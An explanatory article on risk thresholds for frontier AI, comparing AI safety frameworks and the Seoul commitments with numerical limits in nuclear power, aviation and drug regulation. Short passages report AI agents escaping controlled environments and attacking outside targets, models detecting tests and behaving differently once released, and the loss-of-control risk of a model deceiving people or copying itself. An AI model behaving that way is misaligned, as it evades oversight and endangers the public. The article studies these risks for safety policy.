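# Acceptable risk thresholds for advanced AI

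## What a risk threshold is and how the question arose for AI

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity must stop or become safer. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used such limits for decades, often in numerical form. In the 2020s the question of how much risk to accept arose for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The worry is that such a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or could escape human control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first safety frameworks to September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, so writing one requires the developer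 to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Comparing an estimate with a limit

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) presented that definition to 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and defined a threshold as a point, set in advance, above which further safeguards become necessary. Setting it in advance is important because a developer who sets the limit after seeing the test results can always choose one that the model passes.

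Suppose a regulator lets a chemical plant run only if accidents killing ten or more people happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers estimate that a tank will leak toxic gas once in 500 years, and that one leak in four would drift over the neighbouring town and kill at least ten people. Multiplying the two estimates gives one such accident in 2,000 years, which is five times the limit, so the plant cannot open as designed. The owner then adds a containment system that should stop nine leaks in ten, which leaves one such accident in 20,000 years. This residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is half the limit, so the plant can open.

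This verdict depends heavily on the assumption that the containment system stops nine leaks in ten. If it stops only seven in ten, the residual risk is 1.5 accidents in 10,000 years and the plant exceeds its limit from the first day. This calculation is a very simple case of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it.

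The plant's limit applied to absolute risk, the total risk a system poses regardless of what other systems exist. A regulator could instead have limited marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a stated baseline. If the new plant replaces an older, leakier one, its marginal risk is negative, although its absolute risk is the same as before. For AI, the baseline might be existing tools or a rival's model, and the choice between absolute and marginal risk can likewise change whether a system is judged acceptable.

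Some regulators use two limits. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn manual from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for inspectors of major chemical sites, sorts residual risks into three bands. The operator must reduce risks in the top band, called intolerable, almost regardless of cost. Risks in the bottom band, called broadly acceptable, require only up-to-date good practice. For risks in the middle band, the operator may carry on only if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

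### Reading a risk matrix and an F–N curve

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a verdict, often shown as a colour, and the user finds the cell that matches an accident's likelihood and severity. The method uses rough estimates, so it gives only rough results. For example, one cell might cover accidents that kill 10 to 100 people and happen between once in 100 and once in 1,000 years. It would include both an accident that kills 11 people once in 900 years and one that kills 90 people once in 110 years, although the second causes about 67 times as many deaths a year on average.

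An F–N curve keeps the detail. It plots how often (F) accidents kill at least a given number of people (N), usually with both axes on a logarithmic scale, so that each major step multiplies by ten and small accidents fit on the same page as catastrophes. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch technical university, builds one from two possible accidents: one kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 a year, the other kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. To read the curve, pick a number of deaths and look up the frequency:

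| Deaths, at least | Accidents that count | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | both | 0.011 |
| 11 to 100 | the larger only | 0.001 |
| more than 100 | neither | 0 |

Each of the two accidents adds 0.1 deaths a year to the average toll, and the total of 0.2 is also the area under the curve. Someone who saw only the average could not tell whether the danger came from frequent small accidents or from one rare large one.

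To test a system, the regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the calculated curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* defines the line by a base point C (the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death), a slope α, and a cut-off in probability, consequences or both. Leaving the cut-off aside, the permitted frequency of accidents with at least N deaths is C/N^α. Suppose C is once a year, a lenient value chosen for easy arithmetic. With α = 1, the line permits accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 10 years and accidents with 100 or more once in 100 years, and the textbook's two accidents pass comfortably. With α = 2, the permitted frequencies drop to once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years, and the system fails slightly at 10 deaths and by a factor of ten at 100.

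The slope therefore expresses a judgement about whether one accident with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each. With a slope of 1, the permitted frequency of accidents falls in proportion to the death toll, and with a steeper slope it falls faster. Specialists disagree about whether the slope should be steeper than 1. HSE noted that researchers had questioned explicitly giving large accidents this extra weight, and told its inspectors to use the expected number of deaths. For AI, where the worst accidents people discuss could kill very large numbers, the choice of slope could determine whether a risk counts as acceptable.

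The best-known F–N graph came from a company's effort to convince its regulator that the design of its petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay was safe enough. The site had large tanks on soft ground in an earthquake zone. According to TU Delft, the project team plotted the site's estimated risk beside that of engineering works around the world. The comparison assumed that society accepts the risk of what it has already built, which is questionable because people may put up with a dam without having agreed to its risk.

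### What a clean record proves

A regulator can count accidents when they are common, but rare ones may not have happened yet, and a record of zero accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the rate could plausibly be: if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

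If the event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n.

Drug researchers routinely use the rule. If 1,500 patients take a medicine and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, recommends the rule for samples above 30, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using 3/n as the frequency of an unobserved side effect may make it look more common than it is. The rule gives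 the highest rate that the data do not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower.

Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get weapons instructions out of an AI model and fail every time. They can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If users make a million such attempts a year, nearly a thousand could still succeed. The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers, who may be more inventive. The chemical plant would need about 30,000 years without an accident to show with the same confidence, from its record alone, that it meets a limit of one accident in 10,000 years. Engineers therefore estimate such risks by analysing the parts of the system.

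### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Estimating the risk from an AI model is much harder than estimating a leak, so developers and governments have looked for quantities that are easier to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold and proposes a different use for each. Participants in the public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their expert survey recommended this paper more often than any other.

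A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny. It is attractive because a developer can forecast the figure before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the industry body of frontier developers, points out that better algorithms let developers build high-risk systems with less computation than once thought necessary. A fixed threshold can thus miss a small, dangerous model while sending evaluators many large, harmless ones. Koessler and her co-authors therefore treat compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

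A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Ability is a better indicator of danger than computation, and testers can measure it more easily than they can estimate risk. Koessler and her co-authors therefore saw capability thresholds as a key trigger for safety measures before a high-stakes step such as release. However, these thresholds may not account for context, since the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a few vetted laboratories use.

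A risk threshold is the only one of the three that limits the harm itself. In principle it accounts for everything that affects the outcome, including the model's abilities, its safeguards, who can use it and how prepared society is. It also lets people compare AI with other hazards. But the risk is hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can set a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail; frontier AI has little history and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Koessler and her co-authors advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

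Usage still varies somewhat. Schuett and colleagues include adequate safeguards in their definition of a capability threshold and reserve "red line" for abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, but they acknowledge that others use both terms differently. The Frontier Model Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which it credits to Meta. These specify the outcomes a company must prevent and the scenarios that could produce them, and assessors then test whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. In February 2025, capability thresholds were the most common type in developers' frameworks.

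Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in autumn 2024 widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They disagreed more about whether any threshold should use compute at all than about any of the other 97 statements. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2, private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute to select systems for further scrutiny, and everyone else averaged 0.79. Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and its designers admit that the questions may have implied that they are. Some participants in the consultation doubted that thresholds are suitable. One objected to thresholds stated as probabilities, saying that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

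### The Seoul summit

The question became official in May 2024, at the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Twenty-eight governments had agreed at Bletchley Park the year before that the world needed to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI, but had set no limits. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China.

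The commitments are voluntary. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promises to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it arrived at them and to give specific examples. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". It will continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies were to publish frameworks covering these points before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

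Like the chemical plant's licence, the promise includes an estimate, a safeguard, a residual risk and a limit. But a sentence near the end of the document makes it much less strict by allowing companies to define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, provided that somebody can assess whether a model has breached them. A company can therefore keep the promise without stating a probability or a number of deaths. Estimates were so poor in 2024 that requiring figures might only have produced invented ones, but the flexibility means that two companies' thresholds may not be comparable.

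A day later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) committed 27 countries and the European Union to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set thresholds where risks become severe. A risk can be severe without being intolerable, so this left companies to decide when a risk was too great to release a model. China took part in the day's discussions but did not sign the statement.

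The ministers described two of the main harms. A model could meaningfully help non-state groups develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Frontier Model Forum names cyberattack alongside the weapons risks as a typical concern of safety frameworks, though the ministers' statement does not list it among the severe risks. A model could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software the public depends on. For weapons and cyberattack, assessors often ask about uplift, the increase in what a person or group can do because they have an AI model. Uplift is a poor measure of loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own actions.

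By March 2025, a month after the French summit, four more companies had joined the commitments, and METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are not on METR's list. Most of the policies describe dangerous capabilities and compare them with the results of model evaluations.

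## How nuclear power and aviation arrived at numerical limits

The Seoul commitments let a company set a threshold without stating a probability, and early American nuclear regulation did not state one either. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. Nobody could yet calculate how likely a serious accident was, so engineers considered a few hypothetical severe accidents, worked out an upper bound on the harm and added several barriers against it, an approach known as defence in depth. Regulators did not directly address how safe was safe enough, or quantify the risk they were implicitly accepting, Hossein Nourbakhsh notes in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

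Nuclear specialists proposed numerical limits on accidents before they had a method for checking whether reactors met them. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested limiting the frequency of accidents according to how much radioactive iodine they released. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The US government's Reactor Safety Study first supplied a method for estimating such a rate in 1975. In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and within two months the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider numerical safety goals.

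### The American safety goals

The committee's trial proposal of 1980 set an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk. The committee chose these numbers by looking at risks that people already lived with. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 100 deaths in one accident counted as about 250.

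The Commission's final policy, issued in August 1986, was simpler. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives show whether a plant meets these goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
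- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Multiplying these percentages by the background risks gives absolute figures. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. The chance of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000 a year, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million. The NRC still uses the two resulting figures to assess advanced reactor designs.

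The Commission chose 0.1% as a matter of judgement, and many industry commenters had argued for 1%. It thought 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about the plant, but added that a plant exceeding this level would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk.

In 1983 the Commission excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material from the goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The numerical objectives also do not cover land contamination, although staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much this could matter to a society. Both objectives apply to the risk to an individual, so a plant near a city can score the same as one near a village, even though an accident near the city could kill far more people. The goals do not include the extra weight that the advisory committee had proposed for large accidents.

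### Core damage and large releases

For a reactor accident to kill someone living nearby, the core has to overheat, the containment building has to fail, the wind has to carry radioactive material towards people, and they have to still be at home. Each step adds uncertainty, and the Commission regarded the estimates of consequences as especially uncertain. It therefore looked for limits on earlier steps, whose likelihood engineers could calculate with more confidence.

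The best-known limit for nuclear power is a core-damage frequency of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The advisory committee proposed it as a goal in 1980. It also proposed a separate limit on large releases after the fuel had melted, because it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melting was much rarer, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, reached the same core-damage figure by judging that the country could tolerate another accident as serious as Three Mile Island once in several decades. With 200 reactors, the figure works out to one every 50 years. Nobody derived it from the 0.1% objectives. The Commission left it out of its 1986 policy, but in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

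In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". Its staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to stand in for. The Commission let them stop. In 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, introduced a narrower category, the large early release. NRC staff defined this as a significant release that happens before people nearby can evacuate. They then used existing risk assessments to work out how rare such releases must be for a plant to meet the prompt-death objective, and arrived at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

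If core damage happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and the containment fails early in one such accident in ten, a large early release happens once in 100,000 reactor-years. Dividing the prompt-death objective of 5 in 10 million by 1 in 100,000 gives 1 in 20. A plant at the release limit therefore meets the objective if the average person within a mile has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being killed by such a release.

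A plant gets its licence by following the regulations, not by meeting any of these figures. The Commission uses the goals to judge whether the regulations are strict enough. When it reviewed a sample of risk assessments in 1990, the plants did better than the health objectives, but it decided the estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing standards. The two frequencies do affect decisions about existing plants. If a plant exceeds one of them, its operator is expected to propose only changes that lower the frequency or leave it unchanged.

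### Britain's three bands

Britain's figures grew out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended a public account of nuclear risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) responded in February 1988 with a document that explained how it controlled nuclear risks and compared them with other risks. HSE later wrote that the 1992 edition defined three regions of risk: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries.

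Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers, who are paid for the job and have some control over it. It considered a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 per year broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE compared this lowest figure with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime, and meant all three limits as guidelines.

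The British boundaries are one person's yearly chances of death, whereas the American core-damage figure, also 1 in 10,000, is the yearly chance of an accident at one reactor. A factory that had a toxic leak once in 1,000 years could still meet the British limit if each neighbour's chance of dying in the leak were below 1 in 10. The boundaries also apply to a person's total risk from the site, so an operator who compared 50 possible accidents with the limit one at a time could find each of them within it and still expose people to an unacceptable risk. British industry uses the three bands widely, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies often use them badly.

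The ALARP test for the middle band dates from 1949, when the Court of Appeal set it out in the case of a miner killed by the collapse of an unsupported roadway. It requires a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This makes it stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, which requires a measure only if its benefits at least equal its costs.

Suppose a site exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year. That amounts to 0.3 expected deaths over 30 years. A new barrier that halved the risk would save 0.15 lives on average. If a life is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £300,000, so a £500,000 barrier would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. In its evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested that costs could reach about twice the benefit where the public's risk was low, and ten times where it was high.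 At a factor of two, the operator must spend up to £600,000, so it has to build the barrier. At a factor of ten, the limit would be £3 million.

In its 1982 draft policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the risk to society should be as low as reasonably achievable. The 1983 version dropped those words and called for no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives. An American operator could stop there, whereas British operators have to keep looking for worthwhile improvements even when the risk is below the limit.

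HSE added a separate criterion for large accidents. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure came from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations on the Thames, where the government had investigated the danger at length and Parliament had debated it. HSE took the remaining risk there as just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects what one country put up with in one place. It has the same weakness as the Tokyo Bay comparison, because people may put up with a danger they never agreed to.

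The criterion is also a single point on an F–N graph, so by itself it doesn't set a limit for accidents with 500 deaths. A line through the point with a slope of 1 would permit an accident with 500 or more deaths once in 50,000 years, and a slope of 2 would permit it once in 500,000 years. The two lines move further apart as the number of deaths rises, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend the criterion to global harms.

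### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known limit is based on past accident rates. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems rather than causes such as weather or pilot error. They reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse, so all its system failures together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

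To check that total directly, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They instead assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 0.1 from systems ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults causes it. The figure of 100 conditions per aircraft was assumed without a count. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit of one occurrence per billion hours, its systems would cause one severe accident per million hours, which equals the rate from all causes combined in the original record.

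The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, together with the rest of the guidance, have proved acceptably safe in service. It also states that the values are not accident-rate goals. If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours in total, and a single failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

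Less severe conditions have looser limits. A "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people, should have an average probability on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The limit is 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" condition, which may kill a small number of people, and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which kills many people and normally destroys the aircraft. The FAA added the hazardous category, which European regulators already used, when it revised the underlying rule in the Federal Register (2024).

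The limits from the two industries count different things:

| Limit | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US prompt-death objective | 5 in 10 million | One neighbour's chance of death, per year |
| US core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Accidents at one reactor, per year |
| US large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Releases from one reactor, per year |
| UK upper boundary, public | 1 in 10,000 | One person's chance of death, per year |
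| UK lower boundary | 1 in 1,000,000 | One person's chance of death, per year |
| UK accidents killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Accidents at one installation, per year |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | One failure condition, per flight hour |

### Showing that a design meets the limit

No manufacturer can fly a prototype for billions of hours, so engineers estimate the risk from the parts of the system. They mainly use two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which may work or fail. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Nuclear engineers commonly use an event tree to set out the course of an accident and fault trees to calculate the probability at each branch.

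Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. Multiplying that by the other two figures gives core damage once in 2 million years.

If 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood or bad fuel, both fail about six times in 10,000, and the estimate rises to once in about 340,000 years. The second generator still helps, but much less than in the first calculation. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to study separately whether failures are independent. They look for equipment in the same part of the aircraft, for outside events such as fire, bird strike or a burst tyre, and for shared errors in design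 or maintenance.

Component failure rates come from tests and service records. A fault that nobody notices needs special care because it may persist over many flights. In an FAA example, a hidden fault arises four times per million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present reaches 4 in 1,000 by the end of that interval. A second, obvious fault has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million during a flight of two and a half hours. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a billion. The design still fails, because another rule limits the chance that such a hidden fault is present to 1 in 1,000. A separate rule requires engineers to assume that the hidden fault has already occurred and show that the remaining protection is still reliable enough.

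The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe matters more than any of these probabilities, and it applies however unlikely the manufacturer calculates the failure to be. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so physically implausible that the agency does not expect it ever to happen. Meeting the billion-hour figure is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

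Aviation treats software differently, and confidence in complicated software rests largely on how its makers developed it. Exhaustive testing of complex, highly integrated systems may be impossible because nobody can list every state the system could enter. In those cases the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process is more rigorous where a malfunction would be more severe.

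### What experience revealed

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year implies about two cases of core damage over that time. The best-known accidents damaged five cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. A single earthquake and tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, by cutting off outside power and flooding the emergency equipment. Counted as three accidents, the record is consistent with the benchmark, since three or more would happen about a third of the time. Five independent cases would be more surprising, because the chance of five or more is only about 5%.

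The record therefore does not refute the benchmark. The same record would be very hard to reconcile with a rate of 1 in 100,000, which designers later adopted as the objective for new reactors, but none of the reactors that melted belonged to that generation. The calculation also mixes designs, countries and decades, and Chernobyl's reactor was unlike any American one. Including small and experimental reactors would add more accidents to the count. After seventy years of nuclear power, there have still been too few accidents to show whether the predicted rate for a particular design is right.

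Comparisons between plants give a more direct reason for doubt. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Watts Bar was first calculated to be about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, but recalculation cut the difference to a factor of two. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in use than calculations had predicted. The advisory committee had acknowledged much of this in 1987, when it listed variable data, poorly understood physics and "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" among the limits of the method. It also wanted a separate objective for how well people ran a plant, because the calculations dealt mainly with its design.

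The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong before anyone calculated a probability. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty signals set it off repeatedly on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

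Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, as they had trained to do for a similar fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how crews would respond when a bad sensor also set off other alarms. In the real flights, the pilots faced several warnings at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

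Boeing wrongly classified the hazard as major, so looser requirements applied. A major condition may happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, the rule against single failures does not apply, and engineering judgement may suffice in place of a full fault tree. If Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have let the system depend on one sensor. The error was in a judgement about how people would behave, so more data on components would not have corrected it.

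Congress responded in 2020 with a law that led the FAA to ask manufacturers for clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. The FAA now tells them to verify, in a simulator if necessary, that crews will recognise a warning and can act on it in time. The agency still considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew error. If specialists find the warning clear and the workload reasonable, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly.

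### Applying the method to AI

Regulators in both industries could set numerical limits because they dealt with bounded systems. An airliner has a known list of functions, and engineers can work out what happens when each one fails. A reactor can release its fuel's radioactivity in bulk only if the fuel is badly damaged, so nearly every severe accident has to involve core damage, which is a definite physical event. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of functions. The same model may write software, advise a chemist and operate a company's computers, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. Nobody has grounds for assuming 100 catastrophic failure conditions, or any other number by which to divide an overall limit. Researchers also know of no event that, like core damage, would precede most disasters and be recognised by everyone. The NRC struggled for seven years to define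 "large release", which suggests how hard such an event may be to define even when the physics is well understood.

Stable designs also helped regulators set numerical limits. A valve or a sensor can stay in service for decades, often in several types of aircraft, so its past failure rate is good evidence of its future one. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may behave differently in ways that its developer discovers only after release, so regulators would have a shorter record to rely on. The British based their limit on a known accident rate, and the FAA could later check it against decades of flying. There have been AI incidents, but there is no agreed count of hours or uses to divide them by, and no catastrophe from which to calculate a rate.

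Both industries also largely excluded deliberate attacks from these figures. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals, and the FAA applies its probabilities only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". A pump does not fail more often because someone has studied its fault tree, but a person seeking an AI's help with a weapon will try new approaches until one works. Such misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, so a method that excluded it would omit much of the risk.

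In 2026 several writers nonetheless urged AI companies to copy these industries. David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *The Atlantic* that autumn that the era of trial and error was over, and that laboratories needed careful planning and several layers of protection so that an inevitable human mistake would not become a disaster. He cited a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments and attacked outside targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 releases of advanced models and led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the essay.

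The usual objection to the comparison is that high-reliability engineering starts from a specification. Before engineers can show that a part is safe, they have to write down what it should do, in which conditions and with what tolerance for error. Nobody can write that document for a system that is valuable because it handles tasks its makers did not foresee. The Frontier Model Forum similarly contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have data and know how aircraft fail. Robinson's own account also supports the objection. He noted that the industry cannot yet clearly define alignment, meaning training an AI to respect human values, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently once released, which a sensor on a test bench does not do.

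This is a strong objection to a billion-hour limit for AI, but a weaker one to Robinson's proposal. He asked for layers of protection, which nuclear engineers were building two decades before they could calculate an accident rate. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe does not require an accident rate either. But both approaches require safeguards that fail independently. If a company uses one copy of a model to supervise another, both may miss the same problem, much as one flood can stop two generators. Developers would have to look for such common causes of failure, and they have far less experience of doing so than aircraft manufacturers.

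Akhil Bhardwaj drew a different lesson from nuclear power in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article from October 2026. He described AI companies as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest and one accident could discredit them all. He urged them to regulate themselves as the nuclear industry had, while accepting that government regulation remained essential. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. But those utilities already answered to a regulator that could shut down a reactor, and they mostly sold electricity in separate territories. AI companies compete for the same customers, so a firm that pauses to add a safeguard may lose business to one that does not.

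## How drug regulators weigh risk against benefit

Drug regulators weigh each drug's risks against its benefits, whereas nuclear and aviation regulators limit how often accidents may happen, however useful a particular plant or flight is. Drug regulators set no such limit because a side effect that is acceptable in a cancer treatment would be unacceptable in a hay fever tablet. Under American law, a new drug must be safe and effective for the use on its label. Every drug can harm somebody, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, describes this as a separate judgement for each product. The agency tolerates more risk when a disease is serious and existing treatments fail, and less when safer treatments exist or when healthy people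 will take the drug to prevent disease.

### The benefit-risk framework

FDA reviewers work through four topics. For each, they write down the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in another.

1. Analysis of condition: how severe the disease is, whom it affects and how it progresses.
2. Current treatment options: how well existing treatments work, what harm they do and which patients they fail.
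3. Benefit: how large the drug's effect is, how long it lasts, and whether the trials measured something that matters to patients.
4. Risk and risk management: how severe, frequent and reversible the side effects are, how sure reviewers are that the drug causes them, and whether warnings or restrictions would reduce them.

The reviewers then weigh all four to reach an overall conclusion. Because they use no formula, two careful panels could read the same evidence and disagree, and an outsider cannot check the conclusion the way an engineer can check a core-damage frequency.

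A manufacturer whose drug has a serious risk can still win approval, for example by proposing a lower dose or limiting the drug to a group of patients who benefit more from it. It might also show that patients can tell early on whether the drug is helping, so that those who don't benefit can stop. But the FDA judges a drug by its effect on all the intended patients. If the drug would do more harm than good overall and nobody can tell in advance who would benefit, the FDA will refuse it, even if some people would gladly take it.

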